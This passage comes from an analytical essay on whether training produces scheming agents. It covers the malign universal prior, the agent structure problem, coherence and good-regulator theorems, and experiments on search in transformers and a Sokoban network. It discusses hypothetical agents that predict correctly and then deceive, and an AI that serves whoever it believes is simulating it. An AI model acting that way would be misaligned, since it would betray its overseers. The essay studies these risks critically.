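Xu argues that malign programs need not lose to benign ones by being longer. A program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then deceives doesn't need the deception written into it, because the agents inside think of it while the program runs. The universal prior doesn't penalise that thinking, though minimising circuit size would, as in the puzzle about the smallest circuit.

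Control over the output is a harder condition to meet. The simplest way to read a signal from Life is to follow one cell from the first step, long before any agents exist. Another simple way is to read a cell at every step, which may be too fast for any machine in that universe to control. Christiano replies to the first problem that direct programs also have to specify a complicated starting place, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so starting late needn't make a program much longer. Xu replies to the second that agents could calculate their predictions in advance and broadcast them later, though he accepts that physical laws might prevent them from controlling some outputs.

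The agents might also decide that simulating other universes in enough detail to predict someone's data isn't worth the huge amount of computation, which they could use for other things. Agents with opposing aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that for any given decision one simple universe might have most of the influence, or a hundred rivals might each accept a 1 per cent chance of being the only one to act. The second arrangement requires the rivals to cooperate without ever communicating, and each further assumption of this kind makes the argument less convincing.

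*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different problem. The argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. If the agents need as much power as the people they hope to manipulate, it is unclear how the agents could get ahead. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, since different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible but doesn't show that one exists in this case.

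In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he used to. The universal prior models its data as coming from outside and doesn't account for being run by a computer in the same world. Wyeth thinks agents might be able to exploit this mistake, although he still has many reservations. A commenter on the post suspects that the argument would fail if formalised, and notes that a real machine could only approximate the prior, so the argument might not apply to real machines.

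One remedy is to penalise running time. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a simulation of 10³⁰ steps would add about 100 bits. Both programs in the table simulate a universe, so both would be penalised. A program that finds patterns in the data without simulating a universe would avoid most of the penalty, and its total could be lower than either of theirs.

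### Why the argument doesn't carry over to gradient descent

Xu mentions that Christiano applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. The universal prior contains every program from the start, and data can only remove programs or leave them in place, so any program survives as long as it predicts well. But gradient descent has only one setting of the parameters at a time, so an agent must also be reachable by training from the initial parameters.

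Running time matters even more. The argument works only if the program runs for enough steps for a simulated universe to produce agents, and for those agents to understand their own physics and simulate ours. The 50-step network from the discussion of inner search might run an agent's reasoning if training had put an agent in its parameters, but 50 steps are too few for one to evolve.

The simplicity bias of real networks looks like the universal prior, since both contain the factor 2 to the minus complexity. But the experiments measured how well a list of outputs compresses, not the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can compute the digits of π, yet zip-style compression finds almost no pattern in them. A preference for compressible outputs therefore isn't evidence of a preference for short programs that run for a very long time, which is what the agents need.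 Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that much more research was needed to find out whether the connection was "superficial or profound". Carlsmith, who takes scheming seriously, calls the relevance of the universal prior to present-day networks "extremely unclear".

Some supporters think the argument does not depend on the universal prior. David Matolcsi treats it as one case of a more general argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In a review under Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy lists three conditions that she thinks are enough for the problem to arise: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of universe would simulate it. Such an AI might conclude that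 it is in a simulation and start to serve whoever it thinks is running it. Kosoy believes this could happen to a neural network too.

Kosoy's version avoids the problem of running time, because the AI doesn't have to simulate another universe in detail. A commenter doubted that an AI would trust such abstract reasoning over what it learned from concrete experience, and suggested training it to stop and ask for guidance when the two conflicted. Kosoy replied that it would then either stop constantly or leave enough room for the malign hypothesis to win. Her argument begins with an AI that can already reason about the distribution of possible universes and act on its conclusions, so it concerns what an agent might believe after training has produced it.

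## Must a system that performs well have the structure of an agent?

If a system must be an agent to do well on a task, we can predict that successful training on that task will produce an agent, without counting programs or measuring inductive biases. In August 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, calls this question, the agent structure problem, a "pre-formal conjecture" because nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

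A large enough look-up table is the obvious counterexample. Garrabrant doesn't accept it, because something has to fill in the table, and that may take an agent. He gives the same answer to a program that prints every possible table, since finding the right one in the output may also take an agent. His conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process drew our attention to it.

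The size of the table supports him. With 10 possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 observations, and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, the table would take up 100 million terabytes. A table for 50 steps would need about as many entries as the Earth has atoms, so no process could fill it in by trying each entry.

The conjecture is easier to defend if the agent can be in a system's history, but it is then less useful for predicting what training produces. One commenter raised the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp doesn't search for anything, although one could say that evolution did the searching for it. Garrabrant wanted his definition of agent-like architecture to be broad enough to include evolution. By that standard, gradient descent presumably counts too, so every trained network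 would satisfy the conjecture through its history, whether or not the network itself contains an agent.

### What a proof would have to show

John Wentworth's selection theorems programme, set out in 2021, addresses the narrower question. He wants these theorems to describe an agent's internal components and how they fit together, for broad classes of environments. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he describes the result he wants: a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

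He defines a search process as a component that accepts a broad range of problems and returns solutions. The rest of the system interacts with it only by passing in problems and receiving solutions. The world model is also a separate component, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. He gives "zero credit" to results about what a system's behaviour is *equivalent* to, such as the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem.

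Wentworth's case for expecting search relies on reuse as well as compression. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to San Francisco, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A procedure that accepts any start and any destination can call itself to solve the smaller problem. Training on varied problems should favour a component that can do this, because it helps with many of them. This is a reason to expect search, but not proof that a system must have it. *Searching for Search* raises the more basic difficulty that the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the usual examples suggest, and that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

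Alex Flint, who proposed the control question about the Game of Life, replied under Wentworth's post with a recipe for an agent that has no separate world model. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible models of the world.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with better scores.

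Flint argues that this reaches the same plan as an agent that builds its model first, but generally needs more computation. The computer's memory never holds a model that represents the system's overall beliefs. Another commenter wondered whether finding the best models was still modelling. That seems right, but the modelling is mixed in with the planning, and Wentworth's target requires separate components. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two.

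Flint also suggested a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an undiscovered software flaw to take over other machines. Such a computer controls distant things without modelling or planning anything. Adam Jermyn, an AI researcher, replied that the attack works only until somebody patches the flaw, whereas a planner would look for another one. The word "robustly" excludes the example. Wentworth added the word after a reader noticed that it was missing from the statement he had quoted from Thomas Kwa, who was offering a prize for a proof. Eigil Rischel, another commenter, objected that computers hardly ever start out with such a program, so the analysis should include the programmer. Flint answered that a lump of atoms hardly ever starts out as a programmer either, and that the attack program is much simpler than a programmer.

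### A filter with undefined parts

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) outlines the question mathematically. An environment sends observations to a policy, which responds to each with an action. Altair runs every policy from a class of policies in every environment from a class of environments, scores each policy across all the environments, and discards those that fall too far short of the ideal score. He also discards policies whose descriptions are too long, which removes the look-up tables. The length limit must still allow at least one agent, or no policy that performs well would remain.

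Altair then supposes that some function measures how much agent structure a policy has, from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. He wants a theorem guaranteeing that a policy's agent structure is at least 1 − ε, where ε depends on the policy's length, how long it ran and how far it fell short of the ideal score. This is trivially true if ε is always 1, but he hopes that ε shrinks towards zero as policies run for longer and come closer to the ideal score.

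Nobody has proved that a system that performs well must have the structure of an agent. Altair says the claim isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including the measure of agent structure, haven't been defined. He also allows that some class of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. This certainly happens when the environments are too uniform. For example, if they are all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall always gets out. His outline also assumes that the policy is separate from its environment, whereas real systems run on hardware that is part of the world they act on.

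Either answer would be useful for safety. According to Dovetail, a proof would let developers infer a minimum amount of agent structure in a system from its performance alone, while a refutation would mean that reliable, widely capable systems can exist without being agents.

### What coherence arguments prove

Coherence arguments start from a much weaker condition than high performance. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's programme, describes a cleaning robot that prefers a floor polished until it has polished it, and then prefers it unpolished. The robot polishes and strips the same floor for ever. A trader with circular preferences might pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, ending up with what it started with and three pennies poorer. Its choices are *dominated*, meaning that another course of action (here, not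 trading) would have been at least as good in every respect and better in one.

The version in *Understanding Selection Theorems* assumes an environment that selects systems by how much they have of some resource, such as money. Every action is a bet that may use up some of the resource at first and then returns an amount that depends on how the world turns out. Under these assumptions, the best decision-maker is equivalent to one that maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses as if it gave each outcome a probability and a value and picked the action with the highest average value.

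The system's utility can differ from the amount of the resource. Suppose a bet triples the stake half the time and otherwise loses it. Staking everything maximises expected money in each round, but a gambler who does so has about a one in a million chance of having any money left after 20 rounds. A result called the Kelly criterion shows that when winnings compound, selection favours bettors who act as if they maximised the expected logarithm of their money, which here means staking a quarter of their money each time.

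These results describe choices, so a look-up table with the right entries satisfies them as well as an agent does. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker takes the theorems to mean that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other would call such a system only "agent-like with respect to you". That qualification is sensible, because somebody who knows more might still find a way to exploit the system.

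The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can refer to entire histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. So knowing only that a system avoids dominated choices doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Shah accepts that the arguments have force if we add another assumption, for example that the system values some resource only as a means to other things. A robot that throws money away while twitching then does worse than it could. But a system that values money only as a means must already want something else, so the assumption contains much of what the argument was meant to establish. Wentworth also thinks that the current theorems fail for real agents such as humans mainly because of hidden assumptions,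 one of which is that the system has no internal state.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the way people use the theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit a utility function, but not that a system which violates an axiom will make dominated choices. People try to fill this gap with arguments like the one about the trader. Thornley thinks these arguments fail for completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, a system must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

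Suppose a system prefers A to a slightly worse version, A⁻, and has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits this, because B would need the same value as both A and A⁻. The system might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then makes no dominated choices, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility.

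Wentworth and David Lorell reply that such a system would gain by committing itself in advance. Its preferences resemble those of a committee of two in which each member has a veto. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers arrives. Under one, the first member gains 3 and the second loses 1, and under the other, the reverse happens. The committee turns down whichever offer arrives, but if it had agreed beforehand to accept either, each member could have expected to gain 1. With enough agreements like this, the committee would behave as if it had a single utility function. The reply works only for systems that can foresee such offers and bind themselves, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee that training produces these abilities. Thornley hopes to take advantage of this by training agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

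### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted that policy as the model, but the policy can be constant. If one valve setting keeps the pressure steady whatever happens upstream, an ideal regulator can leave the valve at that setting, and Conant and Ashby's interpretation would still count its policy as a model of everything upstream.

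In Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem, the regulator must store information before it knows what the information will be for. For example, a doctor might see test results in the morning, keep only brief notes, and find out in the afternoon which of many possible decisions to make. If the range of decisions is wide enough, the shortest notes that always allow the best decision must preserve the probability of every possible condition, given the results. Such notes amount to a world model. A commenter under Wentworth's 2022 post asked why the theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem. One reason is that it constrains what the notes contain, but not how the doctor uses them to reach a decision. Alfred Harwood published a further generalisation of the theorem in January 2025, which the discussion forum LessWrong lists among its posts on the agent structure problem.

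### Reading a world model out of a policy

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of the untouched valve by requiring the model to predict. For them a world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from one state to another after a given action. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
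- The agent sees the true state and follows a deterministic policy.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's *depth*.
- For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They prove that the policy alone then determines an estimate of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

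√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is one half and δ is 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. The policy of an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate still determines *P* to within 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. For a rare event, with *P* at one in a thousand and δ still at 10 per cent, the bound at a depth of 101 is almost five times *P*, so the agent may not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

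The method extracts the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30 per cent of the time, and we want to recover this number from a robot's policy. We give the robot the goal of making 100 attempts and either opening the door at most *k* times or opening it more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. If *k* is 10, a good agent bets on more than 10, and if *k* is 60, it bets on at most 60. An optimal agent switches at *k* = 30, which gives an estimate of 0.30. We need only the first action for each value of *k*, so the robot doesn't have to push the door. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

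The result doesn't apply to agents with the shortest horizons, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It makes the same choice whether its best action succeeds 51 or 99 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything useful about the individual transition probabilities from even an optimal policy for such goals.

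Their theorem is about general competence at many goals. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting takes strictly more knowledge than general competence does. An agent planning in a room where the lamp is on whenever the room is bright needs to know only that the two go together, but to cope when somebody opens the curtains, it needs to know which one causes the other.

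### Extensions in 2026

Several results from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows policies that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses its bet by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best success rate on these either-or goals, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

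Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic policies. Suppose the robot prefers a bet on three failures in a row to a bet on one success, but prefers the bet on one success to a bet on four failures in a row. If it is an optimal agent, these two choices alone put the door's probability between about 0.276 and 0.318.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no deadline. An agent needs only the probability and some arithmetic to choose the right bet, and can then wander at random until it has made all its attempts, without knowing where it is or noticing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The result does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent that always sees the same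 thing can then be optimal without a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on *average regret*, the average proportion by which the agent falls short of the best success rate. If one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the agent's regret on that bet is 5 per cent, it chooses the wrong side about 6.7 per cent of the time. If the better side wins only 55 per cent of the time, the same regret allows the wrong choice 27.5 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell apart outcomes with clearly different odds, but doesn't show that it can do so when the odds are similar. Nayebi's bound on the model's average error also has a term that depends on average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper.

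When the agent can't see the true state, Nayebi derives a requirement on its memory instead. If two histories imply clearly different odds on bets that affect the agent's score, its memory must distinguish them. Nayebi also shows that when the tasks fall into separate blocks, the information the agent stores must be modular to some degree. This comes closer to a result about structure than the other theorems do. All of these results depend on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks don't test.

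*World Models in Pieces* (2026) applies the same idea to individual transitions. Good performance on a small set of goals shows that the system models some transitions accurately, but not whether it models the others accurately. Poor performance on other goals could come from a bad model or bad planning, and behaviour alone doesn't show which.

### From good performance to training

The results differ in what they derive and in which systems they cover:

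| Result | World model | Goal | Search | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence arguments | Probabilities that fit the choices | Utilities that fit the choices | No | Those that avoid dominated choices, under further assumptions |
| Good regulator theorem | No, only a deterministic policy | Assumed | No | Optimal regulators |
| Wentworth's repaired version | Yes, as information in memory | Assumed | No | Optimal regulators with the smallest sufficient memory |
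| Richens and Everitt | Yes, a causal one | Assumed | No | Those that adapt well to many changes |
| Richens and colleagues | Yes, encoded in the policy | Given as input | No | Those close enough to optimal on every goal |
| Cifuentes | Yes, encoded in the policy | Given as input | No | The same, including random policies |
| Nayebi | Yes, for what the tasks test | Given as input | No | Those with low average regret |

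None of these theorems describes a learning process. The more recent ones cover any system that performs well enough, so they apply to a trained network that meets the standard, but they don't show that training will produce one. The standard can also be hard to meet. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. That is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about particular transitions.

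The word "contain" in their title also suggests more than the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A look-up table with the right first action for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and the same series of bets would extract the same model from the table. They cite evidence of planning inside trained networks, but such planning doesn't follow from their theorem.

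The goals also come from outside the agent, so an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives and has none of its own satisfies the theorems' assumptions. The theorems therefore support only one part of the case for unprompted agents, that broad competence over long horizons requires knowledge of how the world works. A theorem showing that competence also requires search would probably have to limit storage or computation, as Altair's cap on description length does, because without a limit a lookup table can always replace a planner.

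## Does gradient descent find the search procedures a network could run?

Researchers have trained small networks on tasks that call for search, then examined whether the networks learned to search.

Training starts from random parameters and a measure of error called the loss. For each parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly and the others stayed the same. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times:

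new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope of the loss at the network's current weights, so it moves towards weights that run a perfect search only if the loss happens to slope down towards them. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds enough noise to cross small bumps in the loss but not to jump to distant weights.

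Training can miss a search procedure because the procedure's unfinished parts don't lower the loss, as with the half-built search for noughts and crosses. It can also miss one because something simpler lowers the loss first. A network that predicts symbols usually has a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct symbol. The slope of the loss with respect to that symbol's score has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Once a shortcut raises *p* to 0.999 on an example, that example has almost no further influence on training, even if the shortcut will fail on other inputs.

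### Parity is easy to build and hard to learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. It is easy to build a network that computes it. Let *s* be the number of 1s, and give the network one hidden unit for each of the quantities max(0, *s*), max(0, *s* − 1), max(0, *s* − 2) and so on. The sum

max(0, *s*) − 2 max(0, *s* − 1) + 2 max(0, *s* − 2) − …

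is 1 when *s* is odd and 0 when it is even. For *s* = 3 it comes to 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for *s* = 4 to 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Thirty bits need 30 hidden units, and setting a bit's connections to zero makes the network ignore it.

Suppose the correct answer is the parity of some hidden subset of the 30 bits, and a network has to learn it from random examples. There are 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the hidden subset has 15 bits, a network that uses only 14 of them does no better than guessing.

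The gradient is almost useless here because it barely depends on which parity function the network is meant to learn. Suppose the correct answer *y* is +1 or −1, and *g* is the rate at which the network's output changes with some parameter. With squared error, the part of the gradient for that parameter that depends on the correct answer is, up to a constant factor, the average of *y* × *g* over all inputs. The 2ⁿ parity functions of *n* bits are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of this average, summed over all the functions, equal the average of *g*². If *g* has a typical size of 1, the average of *y* × *g* therefore has a typical size of 1/2^(*n*/2), which is about 1 in 33,000 for 30 bits and 1 in 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

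So the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Detecting a signal of 1 in 33,000 amid the random variation between examples takes about a billion examples. Yet a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the subset, because each one gives an equation about which bits matter. Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly if the labels contain no errors.

This argument averages over all subsets, so particular cases can be easier. A starting point may suit one subset by chance. If the network designer knows that only three bits matter, there are just 4,060 candidates. The training data can also include the running parity after each bit, so that the network only has to learn, for each position, whether that bit flips the total. That leaves two options at a time instead of a billion at once. The intermediate rewards in Avida helped evolution reach EQU in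 much the same way.

### What a proof of expressiveness assumes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and passes them through a fixed number of layers, in which components called attention heads copy information between tokens. Any proof that a transformer can express an algorithm depends on assumptions about how many layers the transformer has, how precisely it stores numbers and how many intermediate steps it may write before answering.

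Transformers can compute much more when they write out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that they can then simulate any Turing machine. But Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that such a proof doesn't show that anyone can train a transformer to do so.

The assumptions are easier to see in a specific task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study how to find a path through a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way links (edges). Their algorithm is depth-first search, which moves from each vertex to one it hasn't visited, backs up at dead ends, and stops at the target. The transformer writes down each vertex as it goes, including the ones it backs up through, so a search of *N* vertices can take nearly 2*N* written steps.

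The product of the number of heads, the width of the network and the precision of its numbers has to grow as *N*² with one layer, but only as *N* log *N* with two. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is a million compared with about 10,000. The comparison concerns how much information one layer can deliver to a single position, and Ma and Sojoudi claim no saving in parameters or running time.

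The width and precision the network needs also depend on the size of the graph. For *N* vertices, the network must distinguish 2ᴺ possible sets of visited vertices, and the two-layer construction represents each token with a little over 4*N* numbers. Each number needs enough bits to count the tokens in the input, which is about 22 bits for a dense graph of 1,000 vertices. So the claim that transformers can do depth-first search means that a large enough transformer exists for each size of graph, not that one transformer handles every size.

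Extra layers can replace some of the written steps. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) edges before it chooses a move. With five layers it can look ahead five edges, and with ten layers, 129.

A two-layer transformer provably learns depth-first search by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and then handles graphs it hasn't seen. This shows that gradient flow can find an algorithm that the network is able to express. The proof relies on favourable conditions, though. The network learns from worked depth-first searches that show it each next step, and these are balanced so that no vertex label gets special treatment. The analysis also covers only the attention parameters that matter for the algorithm.

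### A shortcut on the star graph

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) tested what happens when the examples contain only the answer. They used a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central vertex. The network receives the edges in random order, along with the centre and the end of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. Only the first move is hard, because every later vertex has just one edge leading outwards. Even the first move is simple if the network traces the path back from the goal.

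The experiments trained three networks: a small transformer, the pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each experiment used 200,000 examples of graphs with the same shape but different labels, so the networks faced the same kind of problem in training and testing. Training used the standard method for language models, in which the network predicts each token of the answer given all the correct tokens before it.

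All three networks fitted the training examples for graphs with up to ten paths, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as a random guess would. With five paths, their accuracy was 19 to 20 per cent. Training the networks that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

The reason is that each correct vertex makes the next one easy to look up. The network learns to find the edge that leaves the current vertex and copy its other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by starting trained networks on a randomly chosen path. On graphs with up to ten paths, the networks almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

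Once this shortcut works, only the first move still has much influence on training, and it provides little guidance towards the full solution. Tracing a path back takes several look-ups in a row, and one wrong look-up spoils the answer, so an almost complete solution gains nothing, as with parity. If the network could use any of ten routines for each look-up, a chain of five would have 100,000 combinations, only one of which works. This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions. For instance, a network that tends to use the same routine at every step has only ten possibilities to try.

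Two changes to training served as controls. In one, the network had to write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple look-up. In the other, it had to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct vertices, which made the shortcut impossible. The table shows GPT-2 Large's percentage accuracy on new graphs.

| Paths from the centre | Vertices per path, with the centre | Standard training | Path written backwards | No correct vertices shown |
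|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The last column is the most informative, because to predict the first move without any help, a network has to work out the path internally. GPT-2 Large learned to do this on three of the five graphs, so it can express the look-ahead that standard training failed to find. When trained without the shortcut, it became accurate on the later vertices first, which suggests that it was working backwards from the goal. Removing the shortcut wasn't enough for the other two networks, as the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph and Mamba on none.

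Rewarding only correct answers doesn't avoid the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that existing reinforcement learning methods, which strengthen rewarded behaviour, fail on a star graph with ten paths of length ten. If no attempt receives a reward, there is nothing to strengthen. The paper also notes that transformers can search such graphs effectively when they write out their reasoning first.

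### Examples that teach a transformer to search

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a more general problem with nearly unlimited data. Each example consisted of a graph without loops, a starting vertex and a goal, and the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them. Because it predicted only one vertex, it couldn't copy from earlier parts of the answer. The main network had six layers, and the graphs had up to 41 vertices.

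They trained identical networks on 883 million examples from three sources. The first contained randomly generated graphs, in which the network usually had to look only one or two steps ahead to choose correctly. The second contained star-shaped graphs with varying numbers and lengths of paths. The third, which they called the balanced distribution, contained graphs generated to require every distance of look-ahead equally often and to offer no useful shortcuts.

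The network trained on random graphs did badly when it had to look further ahead, even at distances that occurred in its training, such as five steps. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds. The two networks differed only in the source of their training examples, so the architecture can't explain the failure. A network trained on balanced graphs to look up to 12 steps ahead also managed 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that.

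Saparov and colleagues then worked out what the successful networks were doing. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, and changed the labels of vertices to see what information those weights depended on. In almost all the cases they examined, each vertex stored a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets. Each layer can therefore double the distance covered, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. They didn't find the algorithm when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network, so the method doesn't find it in every network.

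The result from the network trained on stars does not fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation well. The network learned from the first move alone, which they expected to be nearly impossible to learn, and still did reasonably well on the balanced graphs. But it had over 4,000 times as many training examples as their networks. Its stars also varied in size, and on the shortest paths a single look-up finds the answer. Learning short paths may have helped it learn longer ones, though neither group tested this separately.

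As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the training task from 236 million examples fell almost to zero, across 14 random starts for each graph size. Making the network bigger didn't help it find the solution with less training. Having the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were then enough for every graph size tested. But even with the search written out, training became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

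Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers learn depth-first search doesn't contradict this, because it covers idealised training on carefully balanced data, with a width that grows with the graph, whereas Saparov and colleagues used ordinary training on networks of modest size. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers won't solve the task with standard training. That goes further than their evidence from small networks trained from scratch on one problem, and they allow that a much larger scale or a curriculum that moves from easier to harder examples might change the result.

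In a minor example, gradient descent gets stuck in a different way. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) describes a recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters, which predicts a signal that its own actions partly control. The aim was to find actions whose effects the network could predict only with information about those actions. When the actions were chosen by comparing four candidates at each step, information about the action reduced the prediction error by about 84 per cent. When gradient descent adjusted the actions instead, they settled on an almost constant value and the benefit disappeared. This comparison used five random starts, but most of Ye's results come from one, and Ye corrected errors in the code for the gradient-trained versions after the first preprint. The "agency" in the subtitle means only that a system's actions affect what it observes.

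### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner is stuck, and a careless early move can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in game model or search procedure. It is recurrent, so it keeps information between moves, and it runs its layers several times before each move.

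The network plays Sokoban very well, and later work by Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that it does better with extra computing time. We would expect this from a planner, but a large collection of good rules of thumb could behave similarly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internals to find out whether it plans. They say a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

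Bush and colleagues' agent had three layers, ran them three times per move, and trained for 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. They asked whether two things could be predicted from a square's numbers: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Checking these predictions requires letting the agent finish the level.

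Bush and colleagues read the network's internal values with linear probes, very simple classifiers that form weighted sums of those values, here with just 160 weights. A probe could succeed merely because the board itself contains clues about what a good player will do. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's state, and it did far worse. This control is modest, because in the main comparison the board probe was given at most nine squares at a time.

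Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation, because a network may hold information about its future moves without using it to choose between them. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can change it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. When Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside the network, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different ones.

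The decoded plans also changed while the network was working. In one example, the network first extended a direct route for a box, then dropped that route because it was blocked and built a longer one. Parts of plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. During training, the network began to form such plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computing time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like the blocked route, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans and acts on them.

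### Look-ahead in a chess network

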